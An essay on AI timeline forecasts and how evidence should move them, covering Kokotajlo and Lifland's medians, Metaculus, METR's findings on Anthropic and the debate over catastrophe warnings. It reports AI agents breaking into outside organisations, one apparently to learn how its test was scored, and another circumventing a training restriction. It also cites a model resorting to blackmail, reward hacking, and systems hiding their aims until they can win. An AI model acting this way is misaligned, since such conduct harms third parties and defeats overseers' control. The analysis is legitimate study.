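The best-documented modern series comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project collected their past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
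| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The oldest entries are rough. For example, Lifland worked out Kokotajlo's 2070 date from the 30% chance Kokotajlo gave to human-level AI by 2040. The dates in the last row are the January dates moved about a year and a half earlier, which is the shift the group announced in April 2026.

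The largest shifts by far were towards earlier dates, and they came before the scenario existed. Lifland began with a rule of thumb that people in AI safety are biased or selected towards short timelines. In 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of competition mathematics and exam knowledge. His later reasons for shortening his timelines included GPT-4, forecasting models he had helped build and, by his own account, spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines than his.

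Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Keeping it there required evidence for an earlier date, because at a constant hazard rate the median would have slipped to 2029. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication that median was 2028, but the group decided that setting the story a year later would take a lot of work and change few of its implications. In November 2025 they added a note at the top to stop readers from taking 2027 for their median.

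Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about 29 months later and Lifland's about 42. Waiting nine months would by itself have moved a median nine months later at a constant rate, or eighteen under Laplace's rule, so they must also have changed their minds about AI. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that events were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland had corrected errors in the group's forecasting model and accounted for a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. That trial appeared after the scenario, and AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025.

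In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focuses on the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. They shortened their estimates of its doubling time from five and a half months to four (Kokotajlo) and four and a half (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

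### The updates of August and November 2026

By August, AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

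The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this estimate was biased downwards because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the excess over 1 needs almost nine doublings, and the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030. An internal survey at Anthropic had given an average uplift of 4.

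Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates to the uplift method, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Overall, their timelines became slightly shorter. They also announced that their forecasts would from then on assume AI development going as fast as technically feasible. Some of them had not assumed this before, so earlier and later dates are not strictly comparable.

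Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now less than two and a half years away and that the gap between his date and Lifland's had not narrowed. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". One would expect two colleagues who share new evidence to converge if it were settling the question.

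METR's report on Anthropic arrived less than three months later, and Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They looked for the flaw in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

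They also used simple extrapolations for the new dates. If AI's skill at choosing and designing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate, without accelerating further, they expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Their other simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. It moved later when they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

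The blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but thought many people were updating too late and some too far. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace in public for months, so the METR report should not have been much of a surprise. Thezvi estimates that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not.

### Grading the scenario

A dated scenario also lets its authors compare actual progress with the pace they predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event set two years after the scenario's start would take about three years and one month. In August the estimate was 70% to 90%, and a pace of 75% would bring an automated coder by mid-2027.

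*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, had been more favorable. It found that nearly everything due by August in the scenario had happened by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. Because the scenario started only in April, a one-month delay meant progress was at around 80% of the predicted pace.

The group's two figures are not fully comparable, because by August it had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. Its largest error was on public awareness of AI, which a survey showed had not risen as predicted. One author replied to critics that the group should perhaps have left awareness out, since it doesn't make AI improve faster. The reason is sensible, but nobody gave it until the prediction had failed, and leaving awareness out would have shortened the forecast. The group also admits that "China Wakes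 Up", the scenario's account of a Chinese national AI effort in mid-2026, has not come true.

How much AI speeds up AI research is the most important measure for an intelligence explosion and the hardest to grade. In early 2026 its score was 17%, far below the rest. One of the graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. In August the score was still much lower than most of the others. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Most of that change reflects better information about the speed-up, which nobody outside the companies had been able to observe.

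### Metaculus and the expert surveys

Metaculus is a website that publishes a combined estimate from forecasts anyone can submit. Its *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can pass a modest Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. On 31 August 2025 the median forecast was 19 April 2027. By late July 2026 it was August 2028, so the forecast date had moved about 16 months later in about 11 months.

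The forecasters' median date moved by less than their own earlier distribution implied, so the shift does not show that they had lost confidence, even though it exceeded the 11 months expected if the chance of arrival per month were constant. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. Removing that 36% and rescaling the rest would have moved the median to about the middle of 2029. The actual median moved roughly ten months less than that, so either the year's news about AI was encouraging on balance or different people were forecasting.

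The measured shift also depends on the starting date. A copy of the Metaculus question from February 2025 or earlier showed a median of 21 October 2027. By July the median had moved earlier, to 2 May 2027, but at the end of October it was 17 October 2027, almost the same as at the start of the year. From the start of 2025, the median moved about ten months later over roughly seventeen months.

Metaculus has a question with stricter criteria about the "first general AI system", which must also pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car. The median forecast was July 2032 in the early 2025 copy and September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026. A year without such a system would by itself push the median later, but it hardly moved, so again something must have offset that effect.

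The AI Impacts surveys ask people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The forecast date therefore barely changed over the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. The 2023 survey also asked when it would be feasible to fully automate every occupation, which sounds much the same, and the median answer was 2116.

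The LEAP panel's median of 2050 is a single reading, so it can't show a trend.

| Forecast | Period | Time elapsed | Movement of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | April 2025 to January 2026 | 9 months | 29 months later |
| Lifland, AGI | April 2025 to January 2026 | 9 months | 42 months later |
| Both, AGI | January to April 2026 | 3 months | 18 months earlier |
| Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | August to November 2026 | 3 months | about 3 years earlier |
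| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2025 to July 2026 | 11 months | 16 months later |
| Metaculus, first general AI | early 2025 to March 2026 | 13 months | 1 to 2 months later |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | 2022 to 2023 | about 1 year | 13 years earlier |

If forecasters had learnt only that time had passed, every entry in the last column would be "later", by about the time elapsed or at most a few times as much. Only the Metaculus question on weakly general AI roughly fits this pattern. The other forecasts moved because of what people thought they were learning about AI, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's reversed direction within a year.

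### Whether the years since 2022 were quiet

The years since 2022 have been a quiet period in the sense defined earlier, because transformative AI has not arrived and nothing in wages, output or living standards yet resembles an industrial revolution. But the intermediate signs have changed quickly. Naam, though sceptical of these charts, reports that METR's horizon at 80% reliability grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

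AI is also improving at research. The benchmark TasteVal tests "research taste" on eight tasks from real AI development. It covers how well a system designs experiments and interprets the results, but not how well it chooses problems. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), the best model beat a baseline set by 24 human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. Partly because of TasteVal, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks AI able to build its own successors is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

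A sustained doubling of research speed would be a stronger sign, and METR's report comes closest to showing one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that from October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would put AI's own contribution at about 1.7 times, short of a doubling. The acceleration was also measured at one company over one year, and it falls to 1.4 times when all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks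 than its competitors' are.

People also dispute what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling its training compute faster. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

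It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's models have crossed even the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

AI looks much less capable when judged by finished work than by benchmark scores. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Either the staff greatly overestimated the effect, or something other than their effort, such as computing power, limits the research. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% reliability on real tasks inside AI companies only when the tasks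 take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates of METR horizons based on capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and the figure in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too long.

Revenue has come closer to the forecasts. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. But customers may pay for a tool long before anyone can tell how much more they produce with it.

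How much these years should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. A sceptic who thought in 2022 that AI would soon stop improving has been wrong for four years, but one who expected AI to master well-defined tasks that can be graded automatically long before it could do a researcher's ordinary work has been roughly right. The evidence for fast progress in AI research is much stronger than the evidence that most people's lives are about to change.

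### Errors in both directions

Some confident forecasts of fast progress have clearly failed. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a rating of mostly false to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. By AGI he meant a program that could prove theorems as well as he could, and his company didn't have one by then. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize) in 2025. None did, but a single failure at 60% is weak evidence about the forecaster's judgment.

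Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. The article gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes the prediction as imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner.

Informed people have also underestimated the pace of change. In a 2021 forecast of the next five years, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. As Astral Codex Ten notes, both happened in late 2022. METR's staff did not expect AI research to accelerate substantially in 2026, according to thezvi, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make it only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. People who looked only at released models had some excuse,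 because the acceleration is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic has kept for internal use.

Short-term results would sort good forecasters from bad ones more quickly if everyone's long-term view depended on them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025, so those scores test their view to some extent. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability can expect scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline, so high scores don't count against her view.

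The length of task that AI can complete depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, the length AI completes half the time is about 20 times METR's figure. Its author had expected about 4 times METR's figure. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks the length is a half to a third of METR's figure.

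## Why catastrophe forecasts get little evidence in advance

Forecasters who expect extinction have much less evidence to check their view against while they wait than forecasters who expect rapid change, who can look at benchmark scores, research speed and revenue. Anyone who looks will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the danger was large or small, because nobody would be alive to observe an extinction. Some researchers have therefore concluded that a long history of survival is poor evidence of safety.

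### Whether survival is evidence of safety

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that we cannot simply infer from life's nearly four billion years on Earth that disasters capable of ending it are extremely rare. This is because of an observation selection effect: observers can only ever find that their own species has survived up to the moment they look. In a shorter version for *Nature*, they added that intelligent life may need at least 4.6 billion years to appear. If so, we cannot use Earth's survival for that long to rule out, with 99% confidence, that disasters typically sterilise a region like ours every thousand years.

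Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put a number on the effect. They imagine a supervolcanic eruption that has a chance P of happening in a given period, and a chance Q that humans survive it if it does. Since humans are here to ask, either there was no eruption, which has a probability of 1 − P, or there was one and they survived it, which has a probability of P × Q. So:

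chance of a past eruption, given that humans exist = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption (P) is 50% and the chance that humanity survives it (Q) is 10%, survivors who relied on their geological record would put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, when it is really 5.5 times as high. The error grows as the event becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

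Two physicists, Hut and Rees, argued that particle accelerators could not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice. They prefer evidence that does not come from Earth's own past, such as estimates of the risk from a passing black hole based on the stars around us.

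Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the effect is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. Thomas compares Jack, a human, with Jill, a Martian whose own species faces no risk of extinction. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity, but both know Earth's whole history and so have the same evidence about eruptions. Jill should clearly treat Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to conclude anything else, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

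For someone who already knows the real eruption rate, 5.5 is how many times rarer eruptions will look to survivors. Jack's question is different because he doesn't know the real rate, so he must also consider how likely humans were to survive at each possible rate. Suppose that eleven periods have passed with one eruption, that humans have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and that the chance of an eruption per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

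| Jack's evidence | Its chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Its chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Effect on Jack's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | favours 1 in 11 by a factor of 281 |
| There was one eruption, given that humans survived | 39% | 10% | favours 1 in 2 by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | favours 1 in 11 by a factor of 72 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors should expect to find few eruptions in their past, which is why the second row favours the higher rate. Thomas objects that they leave out the first row. With both rows included, Jack should believe the real rate is close to the one he observes, just as he would if he were tossing a coin.

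The anthropic shadow appeals to people because it resembles survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that lasted because the failed ones are no longer visible. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found ten centenarians anyway. If he had instead picked ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Thomas thinks Jack's position is closer to the second study, but admits that the argument depends on whether ordinary reasoning about chance still holds when the outcome affects how many observers exist, which philosophers dispute.

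The dispute makes less practical difference than one might expect. Tegmark and Bostrom used data on when planets formed to avoid the selection effect, and concluded with 95% confidence that disasters that destroy whole regions of space are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years by using all the evidence in the ordinary way.

Even if Thomas is right, survival so far is not strong evidence that future AI will be safe. People who fear extinction from AI mostly did not think that the systems of 2015 or 2023 could cause it. They and their critics both expected humanity to survive those systems, so its survival is not evidence for either side. But the anthropic shadow cannot account for a lack of smaller disasters. In the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, the underestimate disappears when humanity is certain to survive the event (Q = 100%), because there would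 always be people left to observe it. This applies to an AI accident that killed a thousand people. If a forecast implied that such accidents should have happened by now, their absence counts against it.

### When silence counts

Suppose a forecaster thinks that if AI is dangerous, there is a 10% chance each year of a serious accident that everyone can see, and that if AI is safe there is none. The chance of ten years without such an accident is then 0.9^10, or 35%, if AI is dangerous, and 100% if it is safe. Ten years without an accident should therefore multiply her odds that AI is dangerous by 0.35. Her probability of danger should fall to 26% if she started at 50%, and to 76% if she started at 90%.

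She might instead think that dangerous AI would give no sign until it was capable enough to defeat human control. Weaker systems might be unable to do much harm, or might behave well while people could still correct them. In that case, ten quiet years are equally likely whether AI is dangerous or safe, so they don't change her odds.

This belief is consistent, but serious accidents can happen in a safe world too, through ordinary mistakes. If she thinks they are no more likely in a dangerous world, she cannot treat one as evidence of danger. The table below uses invented figures for someone who is unsure which kind of danger to expect.

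| Hypothesis | Yearly chance of a serious accident | Belief at the start | After ten quiet years | After an accident in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger with early signs | 10% | 30% | 14% | 81% |
| Danger without early signs | 1% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Safety | 1% | 50% | 61% | 14% |

Her total belief in danger starts at 50%, falls to 39% after ten quiet years, and rises to 86% after an accident. An accident makes danger without early signs much less likely, because it is evidence that danger is visible in advance.

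Quiet years also change what kind of danger she expects. Danger without early signs made up 40% of her belief in danger at the start, and it makes up 63% after a quiet decade. Bayes' rule requires this shift, but it looks like an excuse to a critic because her warnings get harder to test the longer nothing happens. The critic can tell whether it is one by checking whether her total belief in danger has fallen. If it hasn't, she has ignored the quiet decade.

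Under conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster cannot dismiss every quiet year on the grounds that danger gives no early signs and then treat the first accident as proof. But a quiet year may lower her belief in danger only slightly. If an accident has a 1% yearly chance in a dangerous world and a 0.1% chance in a safe one, a quiet decade multiplies the odds of danger by 0.91, while an accident multiplies them by 10. She may therefore give little weight to quiet years and a lot to an accident, as long as she expected accidents to be rare beforehand.

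### Are the warnings unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse the best-known catastrophe forecasters of holding a view that no evidence could count against. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems unpredictable preferences that are very unlikely to match human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that once such systems are more powerful than people, the systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

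Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with evidence behind it, not for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, and then claimed that their theory had always been compatible with both.

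Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour reveals little about a system whose makers trained it repeatedly until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They say the cookies are consistent with both generosity and poisoning, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence.

The comparison is fair in that friendly behaviour, such as sharing cookies, is likely on either theory and so does little to separate them. What people should believe therefore depends on how plausible each theory was beforehand. We can judge that from experience with colleagues, because people have shared food at work countless times and almost none of them were poisoners. Nobody has similar experience of systems more capable than humans. The analogy shows that Yudkowsky and Soares need a strong argument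 for their starting point, but it does not show that they lack one.

They do offer some evidence from current systems. Their online appendix lists cases such as an AI model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to let a person die in a constructed scenario, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human, so they count against the idea that AI systems have alien drives. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster for everyone else, so showing that the drives are human would not show that they are safe.

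Another comment there, more damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that researchers knew long before the current debate that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. If everyone in the field already expected such failures, more of them cannot be evidence for the forecasters of extinction over other experts. They can still be evidence against anyone who expected AI systems to do exactly what their makers intended.

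Defenders also reject the demand for direct observation. One commenter argued that there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only in very capable systems, and that logical and structural arguments remain valid even when no one can yet observe the result. Engineers reason this way when they warn that a bridge which has carried cars safely for years will collapse under a heavy truck. Their warning is credible because tests of steel and concrete elsewhere support each step. A structural argument about AI needs similar support, for example from experiments on whether a system keeps the goals it learned in training when it gains new abilities.

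Whether current systems can provide such support depends on the book's central claim, that people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares write that before some point an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and that after it the AI would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their safety methods only before that point, but every method must already work when the AI reaches it.

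Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They give the example of Microsoft, which they consider too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but much too weak to take over the world. They argue that AI systems should also pass through this middle range, and that people will be able to find and correct problems along the way. As evidence, they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models much more obedient by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them.

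Yudkowsky and Soares reply that gradual growth would not help much. They compare AI to enslaved young dragons, which will turn on their owner once fully grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. A commenter on the forum offered the real example of early humans, who were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a further gain in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* transform the planet.

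If AI passes slowly through a middle range in which it can resist some control and do some harm, a dangerous system should cause visible trouble there. The catastrophe forecast could then be tested, because an absence of trouble would be good evidence of safety. If the change is abrupt, or if systems conceal their aims until they can win, an absence of trouble is weak evidence. But the optimistic forecast, that problems can be fixed as they appear, is then just as hard to test. Both sides would expect fixes to work on systems too weak to resist, so the fixes that worked from GPT-1 to GPT-5 don't show that the same approach will work on systems that can resist.

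### The argument from the next dose

People who repeatedly warn of a danger are accused of having been wrong every time. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answers this complaint in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and his doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe. He takes it and is fine. She warns him again at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and he is fine both times. By now he thinks she is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that the doctor never predicted death at the lower doses. She said that some dose was bound to kill him and that the next one might.

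How much trust a forecaster should lose after a series of safe steps depends on how confident her warnings were. Suppose a listener considers two theories equally likely, one giving each step a 2% chance of disaster and the other giving it none. After three safe steps, the listener's confidence in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. If the listener instead divides their trust equally between a forecaster who predicts disaster with 90% probability at each step and one who thinks it almost impossible, their estimate of the chance of disaster at the next step should fall from 45% to 0.09% after three safe steps.

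Alexander applies the argument to a proposed Californian law on testing large AI systems. Opponents said that safety advocates had already worried about systems trained with a hundredth and a tenth of the computing power the law would cover, and that those systems had proved harmless. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists by 2500, so it makes sense to keep checking whether it can yet. He admits he was mistaken to dismiss claims in 2024 that President Biden had dementia on the grounds that Biden's opponents had said the same in 2020 and 2022. At Biden's age the chance of developing dementia was about 4% a year, so after two years without checking there was about an 8% chance that he had developed it.

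Alexander also limits the argument to events that must happen eventually and become more likely at each step. His imaginary character Penny Panic announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Nothing makes that outcome inevitable or more likely with each election, so each false prediction should count against her if she was confident.

AI capable of serious harm seems to meet both conditions, since capability keeps rising and a capable system could hack and design weapons, among other things. It is much less clear that human extinction meets them. Any drug is fatal at some dose, but Barnett and colleagues would deny that AI must be fatal to humanity at some level of capability. For someone who shares their doubt, extinction warnings are partly like the doctor's and partly like Penny Panic's. Each safe step then makes it more likely that no fatal dose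 exists, but if there is one, the step may also bring it closer. The two hope functions moved apart in the same way.

### A century of alarms

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that the history of similar fears should make people suspicious of AI warnings. He finds no popular fear that technology would end civilisation until just after the First World War, and nearly always one since. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Later fears included global radiation from "cobalt bombs", nuclear winter, mass starvation from overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, industrial pollution and an uninhabitably hot planet.

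Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern in past catastrophe forecasts. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, but with weaker arguments. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument. The careful thinkers are never publicly proved wrong, because they spoke only of possibilities. He thinks the unjustified step is always from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and that forecasters of AI catastrophe are taking it again.

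This is a reasonable argument for starting from a low estimate, especially for popular warnings that gave a date. But the seven alarms on the list were not all simple failures. Some depended on conditions that never came about. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so the prediction that one would cause a nuclear winter is untested, and scientists still disagree about how severe the winter would be. Other alarms were right about the direction but wrong about the scale. Landau-Taylor credits the interwar writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities, and the war that followed killed about 7% of Europe's population.

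The list also has a selection effect, because nobody would be compiling false alarms if any of these technologies had destroyed civilisation. By Thomas's reasoning, the list still counts as evidence, because a century of survival was less likely if such alarms were usually right. But it is evidence about how often people who raise such alarms are right, not about what a superhuman AI would do. Landau-Taylor accepts much of this, conceding that the failure of the vivid predictions may have little bearing on the abstract case, that technology has become more destructive since 1918, and that each warning should be assessed on its technical merits.

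### When people prevent the disaster

People may have prevented some of these disasters by acting on the warnings. Landau-Taylor includes pollution among the apocalypses that never came, and says that the normal operation of industry solved it. But he also writes that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements during the 1970s, after engineers had developed air scrubbers and better landfills, and that substitutes have replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. If a forecast described what would happen without such measures, their introduction did not prove it wrong.

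The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the standard example. For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, and many programs would read "00" as 1900. During the 1990s experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport, and some commentators predicted the collapse of society. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing their systems. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax, while many programmers believed their repairs had prevented a disaster.

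Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which is what we would expect if the Y2K danger was imaginary, but also if it was real and the repairs worked. Settling the argument requires evidence that would differ between the two cases.

The Y2K bug was real and could harm people. When engineers tested unrepaired computers by setting their clocks forward, some failed. A few faults also escaped the repairs. For several months in 2000, a program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

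A second comparison, with places that made little effort, favours the sceptics. Several countries, including Italy, started repairs late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, but did not suffer much worse failures. The comparison is imperfect because some of those countries relied less on old custom-built software, and all of them could use repaired products that suppliers had already developed for other customers. But if the most extreme predictions had been correct, the differences in failures should have been large.

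Both kinds of evidence suggest that Y2K involved two forecasts. The first, that many unrepaired programs would miscalculate dates, was true, and the repairs prevented a good deal of trouble. The second was that civilisation would collapse, which probably would not have happened even without the repairs. Successful prevention is evidence that there was something to prevent, but it does not show that every prediction about the size of the disaster was right.

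The same questions will arise for AI if companies delay or restrict a model because they think it is dangerous and nothing bad follows. Supporters will call this a success and critics will call it a false alarm. Tests of the model with its safeguards turned off would be comparable to the unrepaired computers in the Y2K case, and developers who took fewer precautions would be comparable to Italy. If neither comparison shows any difference, there is little evidence that the precautions prevented anything. It also helps if the forecaster wrote down beforehand what she expected with and without the precautions.

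Extinction forecasts are harder to judge by comparing countries than Y2K forecasts were, because no one can safely leave some countries unprotected to see what happens. If a precaution had to work everywhere, there would be no comparison group, and people would have to rely on tests in isolated settings and on the argument that the danger is real.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

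In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another of its agents got around a restriction during training, as the Press Trust of India reported, and the company announced a wide pause in work on its most capable models.

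These incidents are strong evidence against the view that AI systems will stay within their instructions unless someone with bad intentions directs them otherwise. Such events would be very unlikely if that view were true, yet several happened within months at two leading companies.

Reports of AI agents taking serious unauthorised actions should raise the confidence of someone who expects danger with early signs, because her theory predicts such events. The reports show that capable agents do take these actions in pursuit of a goal, and that they can do so outside the systems where their developers meant to confine them. But none of the reports describes agents trying to kill people or take permanent control, so the step from unauthorised action to extinction still rests on the structural argument.

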